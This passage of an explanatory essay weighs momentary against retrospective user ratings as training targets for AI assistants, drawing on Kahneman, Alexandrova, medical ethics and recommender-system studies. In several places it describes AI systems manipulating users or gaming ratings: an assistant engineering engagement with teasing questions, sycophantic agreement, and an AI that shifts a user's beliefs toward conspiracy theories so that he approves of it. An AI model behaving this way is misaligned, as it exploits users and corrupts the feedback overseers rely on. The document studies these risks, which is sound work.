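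The momentary ratings predicted the wish to go back less well than the memory rating did, even though they averaged dozens of answers and were therefore more reliable. However, the students gave the memory rating and stated the wish only a week apart, so their opinion of the trip at the time could have raised or lowered both. With 41 people, the study could also have missed a modest direct effect of the momentary ratings. Wirtz and colleagues acknowledge that they measured the students' stated wish to go back, not whether they chose to.

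The result may not hold for every activity. In the mental arithmetic study by Hsu and colleagues, peak and end discomfort poorly predicted whether participants would do another such task.

### Does predicting a choice show what is good for someone?

A developer who wants to know whether users will return has a practical reason to ask what they remember. But that doesn't mean the remembered rating tracks how good the sessions were for them. The rating may predict their choices because both reflect the same mistake. For example, the amnesiac has no bad memories of either toaster, which correctly predicts that he will use both, including the one that shocks him. Wirtz and colleagues accept this point and conclude that people probably often make choices that don't maximise their enjoyment.

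One reply is that people's choices deserve respect even when they rest on faulty memories. Kahneman and colleagues reject the usual argument for this, that people generally know what is good for them, but they see a better case in the value of freedom and the danger that those with power over others will abuse it. These are good reasons to let someone use an assistant she likes, but much weaker reasons to train the assistant to leave her with fond memories, because the developer is shaping her choices however it trains the assistant.

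A better defence of the remembered rating would show that people stand by their choices after seeing what memory left out. The evidence on this is thin and conflicting. Kahneman and colleagues mention unpublished experiments in which people compared descriptions of a short and a long unpleasant episode side by side. Almost everyone chose the short one, but when people judged the descriptions one at a time, most preferred a long one with a mild ending. This suggests that duration neglect is an error that people correct once they notice it.

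Wirtz and colleagues, however, cite a later report by Kahneman that even after researchers explained the difference between the trials, participants in the cold-water task were more willing to repeat the one they remembered as less painful. Perhaps a description is easier to judge calmly than a memory of pain, or perhaps some people really would accept thirty more seconds of discomfort to avoid dreading the next trial.

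### Judging with hindsight and values

The strongest reason for using ratings made afterwards is that people can learn and reflect. Alexandrova (2005), in *Subjective Well-Being and Kahneman's 'Objective Happiness'*, imagines being delighted by a rival's failure and later feeling ashamed of it. The shame can't change how the delight felt, but she may decide that the delight shouldn't count as part of her happiness, because she cares about not being spiteful and had not thought about her reaction at the time.

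Reflection can also raise the value of an experience. Alexandrova describes a mountaineer who looks back on a gruelling expedition and decides that life doesn't get any better, whatever ratings they would have given during it.

Someone who adds up moments can include the later shame as an unpleasant feeling. But Alexandrova thinks the ashamed person is withdrawing her approval of how she felt then, not reporting that she feels bad today, and a running total gives her no way to do that. If researchers measure subjective well-being because each person is the best judge of her own life, they shouldn't decide for her that every minute counts equally.

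An ordinary survey answer may involve no such reflection. Alexandrova reviews evidence that life satisfaction ratings change with mood and with details such as question order. She accepts that accuracy about the experience trades off against accuracy about the person's considered view, and wants researchers to create conditions in which people can reflect with fewer errors.

Her argument therefore supports reflective endorsement, meaning approval after informed, unhurried consideration. A user who clicks a number in an email a week later may not have given the conversation that much thought. Reflection can also mislead. Someone whose friends laugh at people who talk to chatbots may come to regret an evening spent talking to one, even if it helped her. An outsider can't easily tell whether she is applying her own values or has adopted her friends'.

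### Both ratings as evidence about something else

The third position starts from cases in which every rating is honest and accurate but still seems to miss something. Its premises are these:

1. People can report correctly how they felt and what they remember, and still be wrong about how well things went for them.
2. Something other than the ratings settles how well things went, such as informed preference, life satisfaction or achievement.
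3. A rating is useful only as evidence of that.

Alexandrova borrows an example from the philosopher Wayne Sumner, in which a woman lives happily with a partner who is using her and hides it well. Her momentary ratings during those years would be high, as would a retrospective rating the day before she finds out, and all of them would be accurate about how she felt.

A hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure and pain matter for well-being, can say that those years were good and that the harm began with the discovery. Alexandrova reports that intuitions are split. The woman might conclude that she was happy but not doing well, both, or neither. Alexandrova would let her decide, and objects only to a method that rules out some answers in advance.

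Writers who look for something beyond the ratings disagree about what it is. One candidate is informed preference, meaning what the person would want if she knew the relevant facts. This works well for the deceived woman and for a user whose assistant made up a product feature, but it is hard to decide when someone is informed enough. Alexandrova describes women who were raised to believe that education was unnecessary or even harmful. They thought carefully about their lives and found nothing wrong. More facts might change their minds. A different upbringing might too, but in that case it is less clear that the new preference was theirs all along.

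Kahneman came to favour life satisfaction as an account of what people want. Alexandrova traces this change. In 1999 he wrote that policy should aim to increase objective well-being, his term for the measure based on moments, rather than people's satisfaction. A year later he called objective well-being one significant part of a good life among others. By 2018 he doubted that people were trying to maximise happiness in this sense. Quartz's *A Nobel Prize-winning psychologist says most people don't really want to be happy* quotes him: "They actually want to maximize their satisfaction with themselves and with their lives."

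Kahneman's evidence was partly how people spend their time. Seeing friends was a very effective way to feel good, but people with long-term goals don't necessarily put it first. This shows that they want something besides pleasant moments, but it doesn't show that satisfaction is what is good for them, for the same reason that predicting a choice doesn't. Quartz also reports his view that satisfaction depends mostly on comparisons. If so, an assistant could raise a user's satisfaction by reminding her of people who are worse off, without improving anything else in her life.

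Achievement is a third candidate. It explains why the mountaineer's expedition, or the hour that ended with a working program, can be worth more than its ratings indicate. But it is a poor measure on its own, because an assistant that pushed every user to achieve things would ignore those who wanted to relax.

Other philosophers keep happiness as the goal but doubt that Kahneman measured it. He understood momentary utility as how strongly a person is inclined to continue or interrupt an experience. Alexandrova replies that someone can find a drug's high pleasant and still want it to stop. Fred Feldman also criticises Kahneman's account in *What Is This Thing Called Happiness?* (2010). He identifies happiness with being pleased about things. He still adds up moments, but counts how pleased the person is at each one. The mountaineer can be in pain and still be pleased to be on the mountain.

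In *The Pursuit of Unhappiness* (2008), Haybron treats happiness as a person's overall emotional condition, which includes how easily she falls into good or bad moods. A tasty biscuit is pleasant but may leave that condition unchanged. On this view, an AI could provide an hour of small amusements and get high ratings every minute without making the user any happier.

One objection to this position is that it leaves the developer with nothing to measure, because no rating directly records informed preference or emotional condition. But ratings can still be imperfect evidence of them, just as a doctor uses a patient's temperature as evidence of infection without assuming that lowering the temperature cures it. The objection is stronger when the two ratings disagree, because the developer then has to know which is the better evidence in that particular case.

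Alexandrova thinks the right measure depends on the setting. For a painful medical procedure, it may be a record of how patients feel moment by moment, because the main aim is to spare them unnecessary pain. In a court or prison, fairness matters more than how the participants feel. When a government decides whether disabled people need more social workers, feelings count alongside dignity, autonomy and satisfaction with life. Choosing the measure is therefore partly a moral decision, and she wants the people it affects to have a say.

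Velleman argues that a person lives through each moment and also leads a whole life, so something can be good for her from either viewpoint. He doesn't look for a single standard behind the two viewpoints, and he thinks the wider one doesn't automatically overrule the narrower. If he is right, some disagreements between ratings have no correct answer for a developer to find.

### A holiday that nobody will remember

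Kahneman used a thought experiment to separate experience from memory. He asked whether people would still choose the same holiday if they knew that at the end they would lose every photograph and take a drug that erased all memory of the trip.

Someone who counts moments can answer yes or no, depending on how much of the value comes later. Suppose a traveller is choosing between a beach and a hard trek, each with 100 waking hours. She would also spend 10 hours of her later life happily remembering the beach, or 50 hours remembering the trek. (All the numbers are invented.)

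| | Beach | Trek |
|---|---|---|
| During the holiday | 100 hours at 7 = 700 | 100 hours at 4 = 400 |
| Remembering it later | 10 hours at 5 = 50 | 50 hours at 8 = 400 |
| Total with memories | 750 | 800 |
| Total if the drug erases them | 700 | 400 |

Someone choosing between a week's trek and a week at the beach should take the trek if she will keep her memories of the week, and go to the beach if she will lose them. The erased week still has value because she lives through it, just as a shock still hurts an amnesiac who will forget it.

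The argument for ratings made afterwards is weak here if it depends on memories lasting. Once the drug has erased her memory, the traveller can't rate the holiday, so neither trip would have any value and she might as well stay at home in a dull room. Few people would accept that. A defender can sensibly reply that the rating that counts is the one she would give on the last evening, before taking the drug. But this reply gives up the claim that a good rating matters because the memory endures, and relies only on the claim that her considered judgement matters.

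Under the third position, the answer depends on whether the ratings are evidence of achievement, life satisfaction or informed preference. The trek remains an achievement even if she forgets it, but it can't add to her satisfaction with her life after that. Her informed preference is the trip she would choose now, knowing about the drug, and people might reasonably choose either.

The opposite case is a holiday that people found dull at the time but remember as wonderful. The British Psychological Society published an article on whether the real experience matters if people look forward to a holiday and remember it as better than it was. If anticipation and memory are counted along with the holiday itself, the real experience matters less than one might expect, but it still matters because the dull hours are part of the total.

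Chats with an assistant resemble the erased holiday more than most real holidays do, because a user may have hundreds of them and remember very few a year later. If value depended on lasting memories, most of those chats would hardly count, including one in which a kind reply got someone through a bad night.

### A procedure that hurts for longer

The colonoscopy trial is the reverse case, in which a doctor adds extra minutes of mild pain and the patient remembers the procedure as less unpleasant. Under the axioms, those minutes can't improve the procedure itself, because they are unpleasant.

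The verdict can change when the total includes the rest of the patient's life. Suppose the doctor adds three minutes at −2, which lowers each patient's total by 6 points, and this leads one patient in 20 to return for a later check they would otherwise have skipped. For each patient who returns as a result, the group of 20 loses 120 points, as much as an hour of the same mild discomfort. The benefit of the later check has to outweigh both this loss and the unpleasantness of the check itself, which it easily could if the check sometimes catches a cancer early. Someone who cares only about momentary experience might therefore support prolonging the procedure.

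If only remembered pain counts, prolonging the procedure with mild pain at the end is an improvement. But if patients really ignored duration, three hours of mild pain would be as good as three minutes, and a doctor who aimed only at their ratings would have no reason to stop. No patient would agree to that after thinking about it. Anyone who defends retrospective judgement therefore has to rely on what patients would endorse once they knew what the doctor was doing.

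Armitage judges the practice by the four standard principles of medical ethics. He finds that it satisfies beneficence, the duty to benefit the patient, because more patients return for checks that can protect their health. He thinks it also satisfies justice, because two extra minutes use few resources, early treatment is usually cheaper than late treatment, and the groups that now get the fewest checks would gain most.

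Armitage argues that adding painful minutes to a procedure without telling patients fails to respect their autonomy. Doctors needn't explain every detail, but he says they should explain what patients are likely to think significant, and longer pain with no immediate clinical benefit is significant. He rejects the idea that the practice is a harmless nudge, because patients who don't know about the extra minutes can't refuse them.

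If the practice works only on patients who don't know about it, that is a reason to suspect that some would object.

The practice may also violate the duty not to harm. A smaller harm can be acceptable if it prevents a larger one, but only the patient can say how bad the extra minutes are for her, and the doctor can't ask without revealing the plan. The benefit is uncertain for any one patient, who may have intended to come back anyway.

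Armitage then considers the doctrine of double effect, which sometimes permits an act with a harmful side effect if the person intends only the good effect. He thinks it doesn't apply, partly because the doctor intends the extra pain as a means to a better memory. That is questionable, because the doctor needs a gentler ending and would be just as content if the last minutes didn't hurt at all. Armitage's second reason is harder to answer. The doctrine requires that the benefit be impossible to get without the harm, and doctors could encourage patients to return in other ways, such as using pain relief to make the worst moment less bad.

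His conclusion fits the third position best. He counts both the pain and the later benefit, but objects that the patient never had the chance to weigh them herself. One patient might gladly accept two more minutes to make the next visit less frightening, and another might refuse. The doctor can't tell from the pain ratings or the memory ratings which choice a patient would make.

A close parallel to this case in training would be an assistant that learned to end every session with pleasant chat. The chat might bring users back to something useful, but it would also use their time to produce an effect that the developer had not told them about.

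### Two selves and one machine

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes building AI that serves human preferences. The conflict between enjoyment in the moment and judgement afterwards is a problem for this proposal, because a machine can't simply satisfy a person's preferences if she seems to have two incompatible sets. Following Kahneman, Russell describes an experiencing self, for which the value of an episode is the sum of its moments, and a remembering self, which makes the decisions. He uses the cold-water experiment to show that the two selves can want different things.

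Russell proposes that the machine should start out uncertain about what people prefer and learn from what they do, instead of being given a fixed objective from either the self that enjoys the moment or the self that judges it afterwards. He also argues that the machine has to allow for human error, since people don't always act on their preferences.

Learning from behaviour favours the remembering self, because that is the self that chooses. Most of the cold-water participants chose the longer trial. A machine observing this could infer that they wanted the milder memory, or that they wanted less pain and chose wrongly because they neglected duration. If both explanations predict the choice equally well, observing it doesn't help tell them apart, no matter how many people make it.

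## Methods for choosing or combining the measures

If people's choices don't show what they want, a developer can ask them directly, or look for a rule that gives a sensible answer when nobody knows which measure is right. Most proposals for doing either come from research on recommender systems, the programs that choose which posts or videos people see.

### Asking users what they endorse

Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021), in *What are you optimizing for?*, propose showing users a summary of what a system recommended to them over the past month and how they used it. Users think about the summary for a while, then rate how happy they are with it or how well it matches their goals. According to the paper, technology companies have used versions of this idea under the name "the regret test".

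An assistant's summary might list 22 chats, 14 hours of use and the main topics. The developer could also show a user her own conflicting ratings ("You gave this evening 8 that night and 4 a week later") and ask which should count, and why. If she says the advice turned out to be wrong, the developer learns that new information caused the gap.

The procedure assumes that people judge better when they have the facts and time to think. That is plausible for duration neglect, because the summary states the hours. But users may respond differently to a summary that uses "14 hours last month" than to one that uses "half an hour a day". Giving each wording to a random half of users would show how much the wording affects their answers.

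A review also takes place afterwards, so the user may favour her present judgement over her past enjoyment. The developer could check for this by asking other users, before or during a session, which rating they would want to count. The answer is much more convincing if all the groups agree, but if each group favours its own point of view, the review has only repeated the original disagreement.

Few users will put in this much effort without pay. POPROX, the news research platform that got few replies to its short weekly surveys, was considering paying people to complete them, according to *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us*. Informed review is therefore more realistic for a paid panel of a few hundred people than for all users. The developer then has to assume that the panel resembles the other users.

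### Inferring a hidden value

Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, treat value the way psychologists treat intelligence, as something nobody can observe directly but many signals give evidence about. Their method has four steps:

1. Assume that the user either valued an item (V = 1) or didn't (V = 0).
2. Choose an "anchor", the signal whose meaning the developer trusts most.
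3. Draw a network showing which behaviours depend on which others. For example, a user has to open a message before she can reply to it.
4. Estimate from data the probability that V = 1 given everything the user did, and train the system to raise that probability.

An invented example shows how the anchor can be used to interpret the other signals. Suppose half of all chats are worthless, and users sometimes press a button labelled "This wasted my time" after a worthless chat but never after one they valued. If they press it after 10% of all chats, they must press it after 20% of the worthless ones. If they press it after only 4% of the chats that end with a thank-you message, then 4 / 20 = 20% of those chats were worthless, and users valued the other 80%.

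The calculation works only if users are equally likely to press the button after any worthless chat. Suppose they press it after 16% of chats that last over an hour. If they press it after 20% of worthless chats, whatever the length, then 16 / 20 = 80% of the long chats are worthless. But if a wasted hour annoys people so much that they press it after 40% of worthless long chats, the true figure is 16 / 40 = 40%.

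Milli and colleagues can allow for such links if the developer includes them in the network. They still need three assumptions about the anchor:

- It carries information about value whatever else the user has done.
- No other behaviour depends on it.
- When a user gives this feedback, it is equally good evidence about value whichever behaviours led up to it.

They applied the method to notifications on Twitter, using three days of data from millions of users. The anchor was the "See less often" button, on the assumption that nobody presses it on a notification they value. The table shows the estimated probability that a user valued a notification, given one behaviour. Before any behaviour was taken into account, the probability was set at 0.5.

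| Behaviour | All behaviours treated as independent | Required steps included | Link from opening to "See less often" added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicked the notification | 0 | 0.316 | 0.652 |
| Watched the video | 0 | 0.254 | 0.772 |
| Replied | 0.358 | 0.570 | 0.932 |
| Turned notifications off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the zeros in the first version were negative probabilities that the researchers had reset to zero, a sign that its assumptions were badly wrong. The second version treated a click as evidence that the user didn't value the notification. Twitter users could press "See less often" without opening a notification, but they tended to open it first, so clicks and presses of the button often occurred together. Accounting for this connection produced sensible estimates.

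The researchers judged the final version of the network mainly by whether its estimates looked reasonable, and they had already revised it after seeing unreasonable ones. This is weak evidence that the network measures value. They accept that such a measure needs continued checking, and they didn't use clicks or time spent as the test because they wanted to replace those measures.

With this method, the developer also has to decide which judgement to trust. "See less often" is a quick reaction, so a model anchored on it learns what people reject quickly. Anchoring on the monthly review would give "value" a different meaning. An anchor can also mislead when people use it for other purposes. Milli and colleagues rejected Twitter's "favourite" button because people also use it to bookmark a tweet or end a conversation.

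*From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* presents a model that predicts users' satisfaction with AI-written search summaries, and it also relies on the user's immediate score. The researchers tested the model on 554 searches from a laboratory study and 6,589 from a real search engine. They treated the user's five-point score as the correct answer, so a more accurate model is better at predicting immediate ratings, whether or not users would still agree with those ratings later.

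### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps. The host may refill the bowl because the guest seems to love crisps, when the guest would rather have it taken away. The paper uses a model to study when a platform that measures only how much people consume will make the same mistake.

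A user goes through a series of items, such as posts or videos. After each one, her impulsive self carries on automatically with probability p. Otherwise her reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self gets an average value v from each item until it has had enough, and after each item it still wants more with probability q. Each item also costs her W, the value of whatever else she could have done with the time. Kleinberg and colleagues call content with a high p "moreish". The user's expected utility and the expected number of items are

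utility = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

items = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p).

In each formula, one term covers the items she wanted and the other covers those she consumed after she no longer wanted more. If her expected utility is negative, she stays away. The next table uses v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.8.

| p | Items per session | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
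| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

As the content becomes harder to stop consuming, sessions get longer and the user gets less out of them, until she suddenly quits. A platform that measured only session length would record steady improvement until she left.

Longer sessions can also mean that the user is better off. If p is 0 and better content raises q to 0.9, she consumes 10 items and her utility is 20. If q is 0.8 and p is about 0.83, she also consumes 10 items, but her utility is 5. The platform can't distinguish these cases from session length alone.

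Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content is worse for the user than the best available content, it must either tempt her more strongly to keep going or hold her interest for longer while giving her less value per item. An assistant could do the first by ending each reply with a teasing question, and the second by spreading a short answer over ten messages.

They also show when maximising engagement is safe. If p is never above α, and the average value of an item always stays within β of some figure v₀, the user loses at most

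2βT + α(v₀ + β) / (1 − α),

where T is the length of the session that would be best for her. With α = 0.05, β = 0.1, v₀ = 3 and T = 5, that is about 1.2, out of a utility of roughly 10. The developer still has to find out whether the content meets these conditions.

Surveys can help a platform decide how much to rely on session length, even when they are too rare to train on. If changes that lengthen sessions tend to lower satisfaction, the platform should rely less on session length. If satisfaction rises with session length up to a point and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and moreish (hard to stop consuming). The platform can also ask people how much they wanted to use it. If they wanted five items on average and consumed nine, the excess of four equals p / (1 − p), where p is the chance that someone who wants to stop consumes another item anyway, so p is 0.8.

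Kleinberg and colleagues warn against minimising unwanted use, because a user who never visits has none. They recommend using it as a diagnostic measure instead. The measure also depends on people's reports of how much use they had wanted, which come from memory or from a guess made beforehand.

Kleinberg and colleagues start from the assumption that the reflective self's preferences are the person's real ones, so their formula for utility gives no weight to anything only the impulsive self enjoys. Someone who thinks pleasant moments are what matter would reject that formula. The model also treats items as independent of one another, which suits a feed of videos better than a conversation, where each reply builds on the last.

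*Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) uses a less sharp division. In its simulations, each item has one score for enrichment and another for temptation, and a user's choices follow a weighted average of the two. Suppose one video scores 0.8 for enrichment and 0.2 for temptation, and another scores 0.3 and 0.9. A user who gives enrichment a weight of 0.3 will choose the tempting video, by 0.72 to 0.38. The platform has to know that weight to recover the enrichment scores from her clicks, and the weight may differ between users.

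### Weighing the two measures

Suppose a developer has trained two versions of an assistant. X is more fun to use, and users think better of Y on reflection. (The scores are invented and run from 0 to 1.)

| | Moments | Reflection |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Y | 0.6 | 0.7 |

The developer isn't sure which measure matters. Let c be her credence, or degree of belief, that it is moments, which leaves 1 − c for reflection. The expected scores are

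X: 0.9c + 0.3(1 − c) = 0.3 + 0.6c

Y: 0.6c + 0.7(1 − c) = 0.7 − 0.1c.

X is better only if c, the probability that the in-the-moment measure is right, is above 4/7, or about 0.57. A developer who thinks the two measures are equally likely to be right should choose Y, which scores 0.65 to X's 0.60. The arithmetic is the same for a developer who thinks both measures matter and gives enjoyment in the moment a weight of c.

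A developer who can't put a number on c could choose the version with the smaller worst-case regret. Regret here means the shortfall from the best available option, not a feeling. If moments are what matter, choosing Y costs 0.3. If reflection is what matters, choosing X costs 0.4. Y's worst case is therefore better. (Recommender researchers usually calculate regret as the platform's loss from recommending badly. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) instead asks what the user lost by following the recommendation, which is closer to the sense needed here.)

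Both results depend on the scales. If the developer scores moments from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, X gets 1.8 and Y gets 1.2. X now wins whenever c is above 0.4, although the assistants haven't changed. The worst-case regrets become 0.6 for Y and 0.4 for X, so that rule now favours X. If the developer doubles the reflection scores instead, the threshold rises to about 0.73. Adding the same amount to every score on one measure changes neither result, because only the gaps between versions count.

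If each measure is rescaled so that the worst candidate scores 0 and the best scores 1, adding a candidate that nobody would choose can change the choice between the others. With only X and Y, the threshold is 0.5. Suppose a third version, Z, scores 0 on moments and 0.65 on reflection. Nobody would choose Z, because Y beats it on both measures. But Z widens the range of the moments scores, which shrinks the gap between X and Y on that measure and moves the threshold to 0.75.

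A better way to set the exchange rate is to ask users how much enjoyment they would give up for an evening they would later endorse. Their answers will differ, so the developer also needs a way to combine them. Stray and colleagues describe a food donation service that faced a similar problem. Drivers, donors, recipients and staff each helped build a model of their own priorities, and the service then used each model's ranking of the options as a vote on deliveries. The organisers reported that food was distributed more fairly, and participants also saw the new system as fairer.

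### Weights in a live product

*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of weighted training at the Chinese video company Kuaishou. The researchers displayed the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" below some videos, and viewers could answer "Satisfied", "Dissatisfied" or "Uncertain". The question appeared only after viewers had watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point, so that each answer would be based on a meaningful amount of viewing. The researchers justify asking viewers directly with the theory of experienced utility, although they ask viewers to judge the video rather than report how they feel.

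The question appeared on about 0.5% of views and fewer than 2% of those led to a click, so fewer than one view in 10,000 produced an answer. To stop the far more plentiful data on clicks and watch time from swamping these answers, the researchers gave them a separate part of the model. The training objective added up three terms:

total error = error on behaviour + λ₁ × error on satisfaction + λ₂ × mismatch between the final ranking and the satisfaction answers.

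The weights λ₁ and λ₂ control how much the answers matter. For seven days, the company compared the new system with its existing one in two settings, using 5.1% of its main traffic. "Satisfied" answers rose by 0.93% in one setting and 0.53% in the other, while "Dissatisfied" answers fell by 0.65% and 1.13%. Watch time rose by about half a percent in both.

The trial shows that a company can use very rare ratings in training without losing engagement. The paper attributes the gains to "sustained user value", but viewers gave every satisfaction rating during a video, and the retention measure covered only seven days. Nobody asked viewers later whether they were glad to have watched more. The researchers also used the same question to train the system and to evaluate it. They had checked the question by showing that satisfied viewers engaged more with the video. But they had introduced it because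 they considered engagement a noisy and biased sign of satisfaction, so the check offers only modest support for the question.

### Floors and tie-breaks

A developer can avoid setting an exchange rate between the two measures by setting a floor on one and maximising the other. With a floor of 0.5 on in-the-moment ratings, both X and Y qualify, and the developer chooses Y because it scores higher on reflection. With a floor of 0.65, only X qualifies. Rescaling the ratings doesn't change the choice as long as the developer rescales the floor too.

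The floor is hard to choose. A floor of 0.65 would reject a version that scored 0.64 on enjoyment in the moment and 0.95 on reflection, though few people would want it rejected. Training also tends to lower enjoyment to the floor if doing so raises the other measure at all, so a small error in measuring enjoyment can leave users below it. And the average can be above the floor while one group of users is miserable, unless the developer sets a floor for each group.

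Alternatively, the developer can let one measure decide and use the other only to break ties. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) tested such a rule on Twitter timelines. Users said whether they valued each of about twenty tweets, and each tweet scored 1 for yes, 0 for indifferent and −1 for no. The researchers subtracted 0.5 from the score of any tweet that was hostile to the other political side, then kept the top ten. A hostile tweet that the user valued still scored 0.5, so it ranked above any tweet the user was indifferent to.

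This timeline contained less angry, partisan and hostile content than Twitter's own ranking, a chronological one, or one based on stated preferences alone, and it satisfied those preferences just as well. The tie-break worked because users rated tweets on a three-point scale, which produces many ties. With ratings from 0 to 100, it would rarely have mattered.

### Keeping one measure as a check

A developer can also train on one measure and keep the other for testing. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimising language models for users' well-being, recommends that developers ask users who have opted in to give a follow-up rating days or weeks later, use these ratings only for evaluation at first, and train on them only after validating them. The paper also suggests using established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale, and rerunning the same test conversations after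 each update to check whether the model now agrees more or pushes back less.

A rating kept out of training is a useful check because training teaches the assistant to exploit errors in the rating it is trained on. The check is weak if the two ratings share errors, as when OpenAI used thumbs clicks as part of both training and testing GPT-4o.

The check also becomes less reliable the more a developer uses it to choose between versions. Suppose a developer tests 20 equally good versions, and each version's late rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. On average, the top-rated version will appear about 0.19 better than it is. If the developer builds the next 20 versions from that one and keeps repeating the process, the assistant is gradually trained on the check. Retesting the chosen version on users who took no part in the selection gives an unbiased estimate of its rating,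 but it doesn't prevent this gradual training.

### When the system changes the judge

All these methods treat the user's standards as something to measure. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study what happens when the system can change those standards. In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want to see them and would score each one at −100, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each one at +100.

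Suppose the AI shows Bob one a day for three days. The total is −300 by his original standards. If Bob rates each day as it happens, he gives −100 on the first day and +100 on each of the others, for a total of +100. If he rates all three days at the end, the total is +300. The retrospective rating is the most favourable to the manipulation because Bob then rates even the first day by his changed standards.

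Waiting longer before asking would not help, since Bob would be just as pleased next month. Informed review might not help either, because he could read an accurate summary of everything the AI showed him, reflect on it carefully, and still endorse it all. In the conversations Sharma and colleagues studied, most of the users who had acted on elaborate conspiracy theories also still believed them.

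Judging by Bob's original standards also has problems, though it seems safer. If he had been a conspiracy theorist from the start, the AI would keep him one. Carroll and colleagues also describe Derek, who longs to be a poet but would hate it once he became one. An AI that served his original ambition would encourage him to write poetry and keep him at it while he was unhappy. They compare eight objectives and find that each can fail.

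| What the system aims for | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Approval at each moment, by the person as she is then | Changes her into someone easier to please |
| Approval of everything by the person at the end | Does the same, and ignores her earlier objections |
| Approval of everything by the person at the start | Stops her from changing her mind, or leaves her unhappy later |
| Approval by the person she would have become without the system | Can't help her improve on that, and may still influence her badly |
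| Approval at each moment, but with no influence on her preferences | May leave the system almost nothing to do |
| Approval of the next step only | Makes the system less capable, and still rewards tricks such as clickbait |
| Approval by one set of preferences that the designer picks | Requires the designer to justify the choice, and may still lead her away from those preferences |
| Nothing that any of her possible selves would think worse than inaction | May permit only inaction |

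Carroll and colleagues think the usual form of RLHF is close to judging everything at the end, because raters compare finished outputs. Optimising over a longer period can reveal that clickbait reduces trust, but it also gives the system time for slower kinds of influence.

The scores alone can't distinguish good influence from bad. Suppose the AI had instead persuaded Bob to try exercise, which he hated at first and then came to love. The scores could be the same, but most people would approve. Deciding which changes are legitimate therefore requires judging the kind of change and how the system brought it about.

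The last row of the table is unambiguous desirability, Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. It allows the system to influence someone only if she would rate the result at least as highly as inaction under every set of preferences she could come to have. A developer could apply a similar rule to the two ratings, accepting an assistant only if people score at least as high on both with it as without it. Suppose people without either assistant score 0.5 on both moments and reflection. Y passes because it improves both scores. X fails because it lowers reflection to 0.3, however the developer scales the measures.

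For Bob, only inaction passes the test, because his original self objects to the conspiracy theories. The exercise fails for the same reason, so the test rules out some changes that people would be glad of. Inaction is also hard to define for someone who already uses an assistant every day. The analysis assumes that the designer knows every preference a person could have, which no developer does. Carroll and colleagues expect no perfect rule, but they point out that people often help one another acceptably without one.

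### Criteria for preferring one measure

One way for a developer to choose which rating to favour is to check how consistently people answer each one when asked twice. If answers given a few days apart correlate at 0.5, and nothing relevant has happened in between, about half of the variation in ratings is noise. A consistent rating can still be inaccurate, because someone who always forgets a dull hour will give the same mistaken rating every time.

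A good measure should also be hard for the system to raise without helping the user. To test this, the developer could add compliments or a warm goodbye for a random half of users, leave the advice unchanged, and see how much each rating rises. The rating that rises less is safer to train on, but the developer would need to repeat the test after each round of training because the assistant may have found new ways to please users. The assistant's influence on users' values is slower and harder to detect. The best evidence would come from comparing users with similar people who have gone months without the assistant.

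Ratings should agree with outcomes that don't depend on the user's opinion, such as whether her program runs or her flight was booked. Milli and colleagues borrow this requirement, and the need to consider the consequences of using a measure, from the standards for psychological and educational tests. If more users complain or leave after a company starts optimising for a measure, the company should reconsider it. Some conversations have no outcome to check the ratings against. When someone only wants a pleasant half-hour, how she feels during it may be the best evidence available.

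Finally, users should know which rating shapes the assistant and have a chance to object, as Armitage argued for the colonoscopy patients. A developer could explain the trade-off between enjoyment in the moment and judgement afterwards in a few sentences and let each person choose, since a student revising for an exam and someone at the end of a bad day may want different things. The choice is less informative if the assistant has already influenced what the user wants. Asking early reduces that risk, but new users know least about what they are agreeing to.
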